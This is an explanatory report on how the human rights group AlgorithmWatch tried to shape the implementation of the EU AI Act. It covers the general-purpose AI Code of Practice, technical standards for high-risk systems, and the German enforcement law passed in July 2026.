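# AlgorithmWatch on implementing the EU AI Act and the push to simplify it

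## AlgorithmWatch and the work left after the AI Act was adopted

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in the spring of 2024. It entered into force that August, but most of its duties were due to apply later. Many also depended on documents that had not been written and authorities that did not yet exist. Companies, governments and civil society groups tried to shape this remaining work. One of these groups was AlgorithmWatch, a human rights organisation with offices in Berlin and Zurich that studies how automated decisions affect people and society.

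AlgorithmWatch began as an initiative of four people, according to an early page about its team. One of them, the journalist Matthias Spielkamp, still runs the Berlin organisation, a non-profit limited company that combines research with campaigning. Its *Vision, Mission & Values* lists building tools to analyse algorithmic systems, explaining these systems to the public, exposing misuse and proposing rules. It also commits the organisation to refusing money that would compromise its freedom to address an issue.

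AlgorithmWatch declares its finances in the Lobbyregister, where lobbyists of the German parliament and federal government must disclose their aims, staff and money. According to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it received about 1.92 million euros in donations in 2025, roughly two fifths of it from three foundations (Alfred Landecker, Schöpflin and Mercator). A federal ministry separately paid a little over 420,000 euros for the organisation's part in a project under a programme to promote democracy. The register's figures for lobbying, which exclude work in Brussels, are 30,000 to 40,000 euros and about half a full-time post.

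AlgorithmWatch followed the AI Act while the EU was still negotiating it. In 2022 it submitted a paper, *Innovation ermöglichen und Vertrauen schaffen durch gute Regulierung*, to a policy convention of the German Social Democrats. The paper warned against simply waiting for the new law, since automated decisions were already affecting people. The organisation describes its role in those years as active, but that does not establish which clauses, if any, it influenced.

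### What the Act regulates

The AI Act is a product safety law. Under such laws, manufacturers must make sure that a product meets certain requirements before selling it, and public authorities then check what is on the market, as they do with toys or chemicals. The AI Act applies this method to other kinds of harm, such as discrimination or unlawful surveillance. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (2025) pointed out that protecting fundamental rights is a new task for product supervisors and needs extra attention from them. AlgorithmWatch makes a related complaint in its guide to the law, *AI act* (2022, last updated June 2025). It argues that the rules concentrate on technical matters and developers, and pay less attention to the imbalance of power between those who use AI systems and those affected by them.

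The Act's rules are stricter where the risk is higher, an approach that CDT Europe's *A Series on the EU AI Act* (2024) describes as a hierarchy of risks with matching countermeasures. The Act bans the practices at the top of this hierarchy, including systems that purposefully manipulate people to their detriment, emotion recognition at work and in education, and the use of biometric data to infer someone's race, political beliefs or sexual orientation. With exceptions, it also bans police from using live remote biometric identification in public spaces, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by matching faces on camera against a database. AlgorithmWatch considers the bans too narrow. Police and migration authorities may still use emotion recognition, and the suspicion of any crime can justify searching recorded footage for faces.

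High-risk systems are the category below banned ones, and they are legal but subject to heavy duties. A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive fields of use, including employment, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. The second is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws. It covers AI that is critical to the safety of a product, such as a medical device, machine or lift, if that product already needs an outside safety check. For vehicles and aircraft, lawmakers instead have to write the AI requirements into each sector's separate rules.

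The duties fall on providers and deployers. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who uses the program is the deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* places more of the duties on the provider, who must manage risks, govern the training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and ensure accuracy and cybersecurity. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must also assess whether it conforms to the Act and, in most cases, register it in an EU database. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and inform those it affects. Public bodies, and banks and insurers for certain uses, must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before using a system. AlgorithmWatch doubts the value of these assessments because the Act requires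 deployers to identify risks but not to reduce them.

AlgorithmWatch also objects that developers decide for themselves whether their system is high-risk, and blames industry lobbying for this. The objection is sound, but the 2024 text limits this freedom. It applies only to Annex III systems, and a provider who decides that a system is not high-risk must document the reasons and register the system. An authority can overrule the decision, though this safeguard offers little protection in a country with no working authority.

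The Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

People affected by AI have the right to complain to a market surveillance authority and to ask a deployer to explain the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. Fines for using a banned practice can reach 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches, the maximum is 15 million euros or 3 percent. None of these rules apply to military, defence or national security uses.

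The Act staggered the starting dates, with two years as the general rule and shorter or longer periods for particular parts:

| Original date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for naming national authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including those for high-risk systems under Annex III |
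| 2 August 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |

The AI Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, later changed some of these dates. High-risk systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply stay largely outside the Act unless someone significantly changes their design, so a later start date leaves out more systems. The original text made an exception for systems meant for public authorities, which had until 2030 to comply.

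### The tasks that remained, and who performs them

The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. But it left so much to later decisions that the law firm Bird & Bird devoted a chapter of its *European Union Artificial Intelligence Act Guide* to the further measures that had to follow. In *The AI Act* (2025), AlgorithmWatch expected the coming years to determine how well the law would be enforced. It counted company representatives, along with EU institutions and national lawmakers, among those who would decide what the law meant in practice.

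The Act made the AI Office, a part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, responsible for getting a code of practice written for them. Providers can use this voluntary code to show that they meet their duties. The Office may invite civil society groups, academics and other experts to contribute alongside the providers, so an outside organisation can join a working group or comment on drafts. The Commission judges whether the finished code is adequate, and each provider decides whether to sign.

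High-risk systems depend on technical standards instead. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure. Two private European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, turn such phrases into specifications at the Commission's request. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that products that follow it meet the requirements it covers.

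The digital affairs committee of the German parliament discussed how open standard-setting is to outsiders on 15 May 2024, when it heard eight experts and a Commission official on the scope the Act leaves for national law. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung* (2024), the official, Kilian Groß, described standard-setting as driven by companies and urged national authorities to take part. Robert Kilian, a board member of the German AI industry association, wanted the standards finished by autumn 2025 at the latest to give companies time to adapt, and said smaller firms also needed to join the work. Lajla Fetic, an expert on AI governance, said that civil society was underrepresented in the standards organisations and that taking part costs money. A formal right to join a committee may therefore be of limited use to a group with AlgorithmWatch's budget.

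Each member state chose its own authorities. According to the Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute on digital society, governments had to publish a list of the bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, by 2 November 2024. These bodies gain access to the documentation of AI systems. By 2 August 2025, governments had to name at least one market surveillance authority and at least one notifying authority, which approves the testing organisations that certify some high-risk systems. The European Commission confirmed in its *Stellungnahme der Europäischen Kommission zum Fragenkatalog* (2024), written for the same hearing, that states are largely free to organise supervision as they see fit. Germany missed the August deadline and passed its law only in July 2026.

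National legislation gives an organisation like AlgorithmWatch its most regular opportunities to comment, and it did so at three stages. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann, then deputy head of its policy team, spoke at the May 2024 hearing, before a German bill existed. When the digital ministry consulted on its September 2025 draft, AlgorithmWatch's Pia Sombetzki submitted an eleven-page response, *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* (Sombetzki, 2025). She submitted a revised version under the same title (Sombetzki, 2026) for a parliamentary hearing on the government's bill in March 2026.

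The Commission writes guidelines on how to read the Act, such as what the bans cover and which systems count as high-risk. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but companies and authorities are likely to follow them. Outsiders can answer the Commission's consultations, and the Act also provides for an advisory forum with civil society members. Organisations can also send a joint letter to any of these institutions without being invited. Such a letter expresses what all the signatories could agree on, so it is weaker evidence of AlgorithmWatch's own position than a paper the organisation wrote itself.

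### AlgorithmWatch's starting point and declared aims

AlgorithmWatch calls the Act "a humble step forward". Sombetzki told parliament that whether it deserves to count as an achievement for fundamental rights will depend largely on how effectively authorities enforce it and on whether states extend its rules where they can. On enforcement, she noted that the bans had applied since February 2025, but more than a year later Germany still had no authority to which people could complain about a breach.

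The same two concerns appear in the lobby register, where AlgorithmWatch entered its aim for the German implementing law on 24 June 2024. The first version, the Lobbyregister's *KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz* (2024), calls for AI supervision that people in Germany can easily reach and a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces. The Lobbyregister's *Gemeinwohlorientierte und effektive Umsetzung der EU KI-Verordnung* (2026) repeats these goals in almost identical words under a new title, which refers to effective implementation for the common good. It also lists three papers on the subject, two sent to members of parliament in March and May 2024 and the one for the ministry in October 2025.

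AlgorithmWatch lists four other aims alongside this one in the Lobbyregister. It wants a national register of the AI systems that public bodies use, including risk assessments and the names of those responsible. It opposes new biometric surveillance powers for the police. It also wants Germany's equal treatment law to protect people better against algorithmic discrimination, and stronger data protection for employees. The last two aims would require changes to other laws, so implementing the AI Act could not have achieved them by itself.

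Groß told the committee in the Bundestag hearing that Germany could adopt stricter rules than the Act only where the Act provides for them. Member states may restrict how people use AI, but they may not set extra conditions for putting an AI product on the market, because that would split the single market. The national ban on biometric identification that AlgorithmWatch wants would take several legal steps. The Act already bans live identification by police but lets member states legislate exceptions, so Germany would mainly have to refrain from adding any. For searches in recorded footage, it could adopt stricter rules. For private operators, Lina Ehrig of the consumer federation vzbv saw data protection law as a possible route to a ban. Vieth-Ditlmann argued that biometric identification in public was already unlawful in Germany, and that the implementing law should put this beyond doubt.

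Business associations wanted Germany to use as little of this room as possible. When the Act was adopted, the KI Bundesverband (2024), the AI industry association, called uniform implementation across the EU the key to the Act's success. The Bankenverband (2024), which represents private banks, rejected "Goldplating", national rules stricter than EU law demands, because it would put extra burdens on companies. This is a serious argument against 27 different readings of the same product rules, but a much weaker one against AlgorithmWatch's main requests, since a limit on police cameras or a public list of the software that government offices use would cost a bank or a start-up very little. Like AlgorithmWatch, ECNL, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, advises civil society groups to press for stronger national protection where it finds the Act weakest, in law enforcement, migration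 and national security.

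## Writing the detailed rules: the Code of Practice and technical standards

National law can add little to the duties of the companies that develop AI. The details of these duties depend mostly on two sets of EU-wide documents. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, and a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC is writing the technical standards for high-risk systems.

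AlgorithmWatch's submissions in Germany dealt mainly with its other aims. Vieth-Ditlmann did not mention the Code or standards in the opening statement at the Bundestag hearing, and Sombetzki put supervision and a public register at the top of her recommendations in October 2025. The organisation may have done more in Brussels, which the German Lobbyregister does not cover. Bündnis F5, an alliance to which it belongs, wrote in the register entry *Grundrechtsschutz in dem KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz stärken* (2024) that AlgorithmWatch was also working at EU level to close gaps in the Act, but did not mention the Code or the standards there.

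Before the Act was adopted, AlgorithmWatch told the Bundestag that a broader coalition shared its views on the draft law, which it based partly on a declaration with more than 120 signatories. However, AlgorithmWatch's name is not on the joint letter that 16 organisations and experts sent about the Code in spring 2025, so the letter is evidence only of their position.

### How the Code came about and what it contains

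The Commission appointed outside AI experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead the drafting in four working groups. One group handled transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify and assess systemic risks, how to reduce them by technical means, and how companies should organise this work. The chairs presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and asked participants and observers for written comments. They did the same with the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), for which comments closed on 30 March. The Commission had expected to publish the final text in May, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, but did so only on 10 July. Providers then had about three weeks before their duties began to apply, with a further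 two years for models already on the market.

The final Code has three chapters. Under the Transparency chapter, providers document their models for the authorities and for companies that build on them. Under the Copyright chapter, they take technical measures against output that infringes copyright, forbid infringing uses in their terms, and give rights holders a contact point and a way to complain. Both chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. The third, the *Safety & Security Chapter* (published online by the non-profit Future of Life Institute), applies only to providers of the most capable models. They must set up a framework for assessing and reducing systemic risks, protect the models against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents.

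Signing the Code creates no new legal duties. The European Commission promised signatories "streamlined compliance" in *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Providers that do not sign have the same duties but must show in some other way that they meet them. The signatories listed in the Commission's *GPAI code of practice* include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

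Companies had some power over the drafters because they could refuse to sign, and a demanding code that no large provider signed would have been of little use to the Commission. The signatories of the spring 2025 letter feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up".

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), concerned how the third draft sorted risks. The draft required providers to assess a fixed list of systemic risks, including cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control over a model. An appendix listed further risks "for potential consideration", which providers could choose whether to assess. These included risks to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. If a model wrote worse job references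 for people with foreign-sounding names, for example, its developer would have had no firm duty under the Code to look for the problem.

The signatories, who included CDT Europe, ECNL and the Ada Lovelace Institute, argued that this choice would weaken other safeguards too. Outside evaluators would check only the risks the provider had selected. Companies building on the model might learn nothing about the other risks, yet would have to deal with the consequences.

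One of the three reasons supporters gave for the draft was that many companies already used similar safety frameworks, so compliance would be easy. The signatories replied that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited set out to meaningfully address human rights and child abuse material. Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. This is a good reply, because a code modelled on existing frameworks would have the same gaps.

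Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's general purpose AI code* reports that the drafters also explained the change by arguing that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications with it should answer for violations of rights. This argument is persuasive for a hiring tool, whose effects depend on how an employer uses it and whose provider has separate duties under the Act. It is much less persuasive for sexual images of children, because whether a model can produce them depends heavily on its training data and on the limits its developer builds in. A company that merely licenses the model may be unable to change either.

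The last argument concerned the Act's legal definition of a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models can discriminate too, so on a strict reading discrimination is not such a risk. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) called this interpretation narrow and pointed out that the Act's preamble gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. In March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the Act also wrote to the Commission with similar concerns. The wording gives the drafters some support, but the same definition expressly includes negative effects on fundamental rights. Lawmakers probably would not have named these rights if providers were free to ignore them.

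The final text is a compromise. Its fixed list of systemic risks still leaves out fundamental rights, as Gilbert + Tobin note. But signatories must now also search for other systemic risks that their model could pose, including risks to fundamental rights. The provider still judges whether what it finds counts as a systemic risk. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the human rights group WITNESS acknowledged progress but expected the real test to come later.

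### How a legal duty becomes a technical standard

Standards for high-risk systems follow a different process, which the EU has long used for ordinary products. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal, according to *Bridging legislation and innovation* by Amirifar and Collot, two CEN and CENELEC employees. The Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* later updated the request to fit the adopted law.

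CEN and CENELEC draft the standards in Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21). They founded it in June 2021, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, weeks after the Commission proposed the Act. National standards bodies collect comments on finished drafts through a public enquiry. After the two organisations adopt a standard, the Commission decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal.

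Citation brings the presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act*, this can cover Articles 9 to 15 of the Act, the main requirements for high-risk systems, from risk management to cybersecurity. A company that follows the standards for its applicant-ranking program can declare that the program conforms and attach the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods, and an authority that disagrees has to show where the program falls short.

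A company may also ignore the standards and prove its compliance in its own way, but few are likely to try. Robert Kilian of the AI industry association told the Bundestag that companies were most occupied with assessing conformity. They can often do this in-house, but they have no experience with it and, unlike car makers, cannot turn to consultants who have done it for years.

### Where a judgement about rights enters

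Article 9, on risk management, shows why this matters for fundamental rights. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, take measures against them, and test the system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand. Some risk usually remains, and the Act requires that it be "judged to be acceptable" without setting a figure for what is acceptable.

Suppose the applicant-ranking program shortlists equally qualified women slightly less often than men, and the provider can narrow the gap only by making the ranking less accurate. The provider then has to choose a measure of fairness and decide how large a gap to tolerate for the sake of accuracy. It can use statistics to describe the options, but not to determine how much unequal treatment is acceptable.

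JTC 21 is writing standards on risk management, among other subjects. If a standard set a maximum gap, the committee would be deciding how large a gap is acceptable. If it only required providers to choose a threshold, give reasons and keep records, each provider would decide, and would still benefit from the presumption of conformity. Euronews (2025) reported that standards bodies tend to focus on process more than on a particular result, so the second outcome is more likely. Equality law would still bind the employer, but an applicant would have to discover the disadvantage before relying on that law.

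### The objection to private rule-making

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the committees as heavily skewed towards the technology industry and argues that companies are writing the rules for their own products behind closed doors. One of its researchers, Bram Vranken, told Euronews that standard-setting was being used for the first time to implement requirements on fundamental rights, fairness and bias. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argued in *The role of standards and standardisation processes* that standards must not settle questions that call for a democratic decision.

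Access to the standards is also a problem because standards bodies usually charge for them. This may change, as the EU's Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. According to a European Ombudsman case file, a complainant met the Commission in January 2025 to ask which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC, and how varied the experts in JTC 21 are.

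Industry replies that standards are not laws. The German digital industry association Bitkom stresses in *Die wachsende Bedeutung der Normung für die Digitalwirtschaft* (2025) that the private sector develops standards by consensus, that they describe one possible way of meeting legal requirements, and that nobody has to use them. This is correct, and it answers much of the objection for logging or cybersecurity. It is a weaker answer for Article 9, because somebody has to decide what risk is "acceptable" before a standard can put that into technical terms.

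In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose that where a standard raises serious political disagreement, the Commission should issue "common specifications" instead. The Act already provides for these as a fallback if suitable standards do not arrive. A public institution would then be responsible for the choice, though it would need many of the same scarce experts.

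AlgorithmWatch's general criticism that the Act concentrates on technical matters and developers would fit well with these objections, but it does not address who should write the standards.

### How late the standards are

In May 2025, a few months before Kilian's target date for finishing the standards, Bitkom warned in *Wettbewerbsfähige AI-Act-Normen schaffen* (2025) that the work was too slow to produce usable standards in time. It also complained that many drafts were too detailed and relied on "homegrown European standards" that fitted poorly with international ones. At least one large business association was therefore not getting the standards it wanted, which complicates the picture of an industry writing its own rules. Detailed standards can burden companies, but they can also help authorities check companies' work.

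Commission officials instead attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025). They supported steps that CEN and CENELEC had taken to speed up the committee's work.

Work on the standards had accelerated significantly by February 2026, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), but they were still in preparation. Most rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply six months later, and business groups cited the delay in the standards as a reason to postpone the rules. Even CEN-CENELEC's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*, a report explaining how the standards fit together, had not yet gone to public enquiry. It contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity. A provider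 preparing for the original date therefore had to work out largely alone what Article 9 means by an acceptable risk.

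## Choosing the authorities that enforce the Act in Germany

Codes and standards protect people only if an authority checks whether companies and public bodies follow them. Germany had no such authority for almost a year after the deadline of 2 August 2025. The digital ministry published a draft bill for consultation on 11 September 2025. The government sent its bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states, on 13 February 2026 and to the Bundestag on 9 March. The Bundestag's digital committee heard ten experts on 23 March, including Pia Sombetzki of AlgorithmWatch, and approved an amended version on 10 June. The governing CDU/CSU and SPD voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against it, and the Left abstained.

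The Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) contains the resulting law, the KI-MIG of 22 July 2026. It took effect on 29 July, four days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. It makes the Bundesnetzagentur the market surveillance authority unless it names another body. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in banking and insurance, existing product authorities supervise AI in the products they already check, and each state chooses who supervises its own public bodies. A new centre at the Bundesnetzagentur coordinates these authorities but cannot give them orders.

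AlgorithmWatch welcomed the central contact point and the coordination centre, but objected to the plan for systems the state uses in policing, migration, the courts and elections.

### The dispute over the UKIM

The bill placed these systems under the UKIM, a chamber inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The agency's president chairs the chamber, the two vice-presidents are its other members, and they decide by simple majority. The bill declared the chamber completely independent and barred it from seeking or accepting instructions.

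Sombetzki told the committee that the bill did not specify how this independence would be secured. The agency's advisory council proposes candidates for the three posts, but the government makes the final choice. The Bundestag, by contrast, elects the federal data protection commissioner, who is bound only by the law and has a separate section in the federal budget. Sombetzki also doubted the chamber's expertise. The three members divide the agency's work by subject, and one vice-president, who deals only with energy, would have an equal vote on a face recognition system for the border police. German law requires the head of the country's coordinating office for online platforms to have relevant qualifications, but the bill set no similar requirement for the chamber.

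In October 2025, the first of Sombetzki's recommendations to the ministry was only that supervision of these uses be independent and competent. By March 2026, AlgorithmWatch had hardened its position and said the data protection authorities should provide this supervision.

She argued that the AI Act assigns these fields to data protection authorities as a rule, but the wording of Article 74(8) does not support this. It requires member states to designate either data protection authorities or any other authority that meets the conditions in Articles 41 to 44 of Directive 2016/680, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice. Neither option has priority, so Germany could choose another body that met the conditions.

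Those conditions include complete independence, rules on appointment and terms of office, and control over staff. The federal government (Bundesregierung) argued in its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) that the chamber meets them. The federal president formally appoints all three members, which the directive allows, and another statute regulates their terms and which other jobs they may not hold. Employees answer only to the chamber's members while working for it. The directive also lets governments appoint supervisors, so the government's influence over appointments is not in itself a breach.

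The digital ministry supervises the Bundesnetzagentur's other AI work, so the same three people must follow the ministry's instructions in one role and refuse them in another. The Left party thought this overlap probably failed the Act's test of independence. The directive also requires members to have qualifications and experience, particularly in data protection, but the KI-MIG does not mention any. AlgorithmWatch overstated what Article 74(8) reserves for data protection authorities, but its practical objections concern conditions the Article does impose.

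The government said it did not choose the data protection commissioner because splitting responsibilities would leave companies and public bodies unsure whom to contact, and two authorities might interpret the same rules differently. It added that data protection authorities concentrate on fundamental rights and have no experience with product rules, and that the authorities would compete for scarce AI specialists.

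The last reason is the strongest, because the government planned so few posts. The argument against splitting responsibilities is weaker, because the law already divides them among BaFin, product authorities, media regulators and the states. If the Bundesnetzagentur wants to act against a federal tax authority and the finance ministry does not agree in time, the case passes to that ministry. As for experience, a focus on fundamental rights is a qualification for supervising police software, because the main danger is to those rights.

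The committee heard the heads of both candidate institutions, Klaus Müller of the Bundesnetzagentur and Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the data protection commissioner. Under the bill, her office had a consultative role instead of a supervisory one, with 4.6 additional posts for joint guidance and difficult cases. The KI Bundesverband and Bitkom represented industry. The KI Bundesverband had earlier called for uniform implementation, which fits the government's preference for a central authority but does not settle whether that authority would be independent.

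The final law kept the chamber as proposed, under the name KI-Marktüberwachungskammer, but its powers are limited. Most German police forces belong to the states, whose own supervisors must separately meet the conditions of Article 74(8). The chamber can check that the required documentation exists, but it may not review whether police were entitled to use biometric identification in a particular case. The government left the lawfulness of the investigation to the courts. No authority can fine a public body under the law. Before acting against a law enforcement agency, the chamber must let the body that oversees the agency comment, even in urgent cases. The chamber must report to the Bundestag every year, with the first report due by 31 March 2027.

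### How many people will do the work

In October 2025 Sombetzki had regretted that the ministry's draft gave no breakdown of costs. The government's bill did, and she compared it with an earlier version from August 2025. The planned posts for specialist work at the Bundesnetzagentur had fallen by two thirds. Schäfer, Hoppermann and colleagues (2026), in *Bericht des Haushaltsausschusses*, gave the last estimate before the law passed:

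| Version | Specialist posts | Direct staff costs per year |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025, as cited by Sombetzki | 99.7 | €9.79 million |
| Government bill, March 2026 | 33.2 | €3.678 million |
| Budget committee, June 2026 | 35.2 | €3.889 million |

The two posts added in June came with new tasks, such as offering training to other authorities and keeping a register of AI in critical infrastructure, so they did not reverse the cut. Another 9.8 posts for personnel, IT and similar services bring the total to 45.

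The bill estimated that market surveillance would take about 28,500 working hours a year and complaints about 9,200. At 1,600 hours per person, that is roughly eighteen people to check AI systems and six to handle complaints in a country of more than 80 million. Sombetzki warned the committee against setting such estimates too low.

These figures do not cover all AI supervision in Germany. The states and municipalities bear about 33 million of the estimated 49 million euros in yearly public costs, and other federal bodies also receive staff. The AfD made the opposite criticism, that the law creates an expensive new bureaucracy. The government called its estimates uncertain and expected to adjust them after an evaluation. The posts in the table are a stated need, not a count of people the agency has hired, because ministries and parliament settle the details in each year's budget.

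### A public register of the state's AI

AlgorithmWatch's most detailed proposal was a public register of the AI systems that authorities use. The Act already provides for an EU database, but it covers only systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III and holds little information about each one. Entries on policing and migration go into a section closed to the public. A program that forwards citizens' letters to the right office would not appear in the database, and the entry for a tool that assesses benefit claims might have too little detail for a claimant to understand the tool's effects.

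The proposed register would cover all automated decision systems in the federal administration, whatever their level of risk. Each entry would describe the problem the system is meant to solve and its specific aim, such as cutting costs or supporting officials' decisions. It would set out the legal and ethical requirements, all effects on fundamental rights and the measures taken against harm. It would give the system's energy use and emissions, and name those responsible for designing and introducing it. The Bundesnetzagentur would run the register and connect it to the EU database so officials would not have to enter the same information twice.

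AlgorithmWatch had already developed a technical plan with partners from research and public administration. It argued that authorities would benefit too, because they could find software that another office already used instead of commissioning their own. The digital ministry runs a "marketplace of AI possibilities" for this purpose, but a voluntary list will have gaps, and officials are least likely to list systems that have caused trouble.

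For her legal argument, Sombetzki drew on a 2025 article by the jurist Jonas Botta, who also appeared at the hearing. She argued that EU law permits such a register because it makes the administration more transparent without restricting trade in AI products. The Netherlands already has one. The German constitution, however, does not currently allow a joint register of the federation and the states. A federal law could bind state authorities only where they carry out federal law, so a federal register would leave out much of what police forces, schools and town halls use, unless the states set up their own registers. Sombetzki does not specify in her statement how much an entry should disclose about police systems, where some details could help suspects avoid detection.

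The Greens proposed a motion to turn the ministry's marketplace into a binding public register. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD rejected the motion, which also contained twenty other demands. None of the parties' recorded statements includes a specific reason for rejecting the register.

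The law does contain a register, but it covers high-risk AI in critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, and is closed to the public. The AI Act required Germany to keep it, so it is not a partial concession to AlgorithmWatch.

### A board to advise the regulator

The ministry's draft of September 2025 gave civil society no role in supervision. AlgorithmWatch asked for an advisory board modelled on the one that advises Germany's coordinator for online platforms. Members from civil society, research and business could question the authorities and commission studies. They would also see reports from the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting where companies test AI systems. The board would set its own rules of procedure, meet in public and have a paid office.

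The government's bill required the coordination centre to involve civil society, trade unions, business, researchers and the states in an "appropriate, transparent and regular" manner. AlgorithmWatch had earlier complained about the lack of such a requirement, but the government stated that no single submission had substantially determined the bill's content. Sombetzki still found the clause too vague. It gives nobody a seat or a right to documents, and the agency has to agree the procedure with the ministry.

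The committee did not add a board, but in a resolution accompanying the law it promised to consult representatives of public administration, business, civil society and research every six months. These meetings may help members of parliament notice problems early, but they are a poor substitute for a board because participants will advise the parliament, not the authority that decides cases, and will have no right to see the authority's files.

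### Complaints and access to documents

In its September draft, the ministry promised a complaints system that was "easily accessible, barrier-free and user-friendly". The government's bill replaced these words with a reference to the rules on accessible websites, and Sombetzki asked for them back. The committee restored them, explaining that such requirements belonged in the law itself, not just in the explanatory notes.

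This is the clearest match between a demand by AlgorithmWatch and the final text, but it is weak evidence of influence because the wording was originally the ministry's and the committee did not say who had persuaded it. The committee also added that the system should allow "sufficiently precise and reasonably substantiated complaints", which could be difficult to make for someone who only suspects that software rejected their application.

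AlgorithmWatch also wanted the Bundesnetzagentur to remain the complainant's contact until the case ended, but the law does not require this. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI credit score, the applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur without knowing which authority is responsible. The agency passes the complaint to BaFin and informs the applicant, who then has to deal with BaFin. The Greens' proposal for binding deadlines and progress updates also failed.

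The right to an explanation is hard to use, because people often do not know that AI was involved in a decision. AlgorithmWatch therefore asked for practical help and information campaigns, but the law creates no such service. It does allow fines of up to 50,000 euros for deployers, other than public bodies, who fail to give a required explanation in fields such as employment and education.

Article 77 of the 2024 Act gives bodies that protect fundamental rights investigative powers that individuals lack. They may request the documentation of a high-risk system if they need it for their work. If the documents are not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. An equality body could use these powers to examine a hiring program that seems to disadvantage older applicants. AlgorithmWatch wanted more bodies on Germany's list, including the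 states' anti-discrimination offices and the federal agency that protects children in the media. It also wanted the law to name the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency among the authorities that market surveillance authorities must involve.

The Bundesgesetzblatt text names the data protection authorities, the future cybersecurity supervisor and the competition authority, but not the anti-discrimination agency. The omission has limited practical effect because the list is not exhaustive and the government's explanatory notes mention the agency. The law also requires the Bundesnetzagentur to forward relevant complaints to Article 77 bodies, and requires supervisors and these bodies to inform each other of planned measures. But the government must involve only the named authorities when it evaluates the law, so the anti-discrimination agency is not guaranteed a role in the evaluation.

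### Biometric identification in public

AlgorithmWatch still wanted the KI-MIG to ban biometric identification in public, whether live or in recorded footage. Like Vieth-Ditlmann in 2024, Sombetzki argued that police had no legal basis for either practice, but she saw a need to act because police had repeatedly stretched existing powers to justify them. The interior and justice ministries had also drafted powers to compare faces automatically with images from the internet, and she considered parts of these drafts incompatible with the Act.

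The final law contains no such ban, and the committee rejected the Greens' motion to rule out both practices. The police would still need a legal basis to use the technology. Whether they get one depends on separate police legislation, where AlgorithmWatch would have to make its case again.

### What the law adopted

By late January 2028, within 18 months, the government must evaluate how the authorities have performed their tasks and worked together, and report the results to the Bundestag. A second evaluation, due within three years, must also consider whether the authorities have enough money and staff, and what consumer and civil society groups think. AlgorithmWatch therefore has no guaranteed hearing in the first evaluation.

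The table compares AlgorithmWatch's main demands with the outcome:

| Demand | Outcome in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data protection authorities supervise AI in policing, migration, justice and elections | Refused; the UKIM supervises federal bodies, and the states choose supervisors for their own |
| Sufficient staff at the Bundesnetzagentur | 35.2 specialist posts estimated, against 99.7 in August 2025 |
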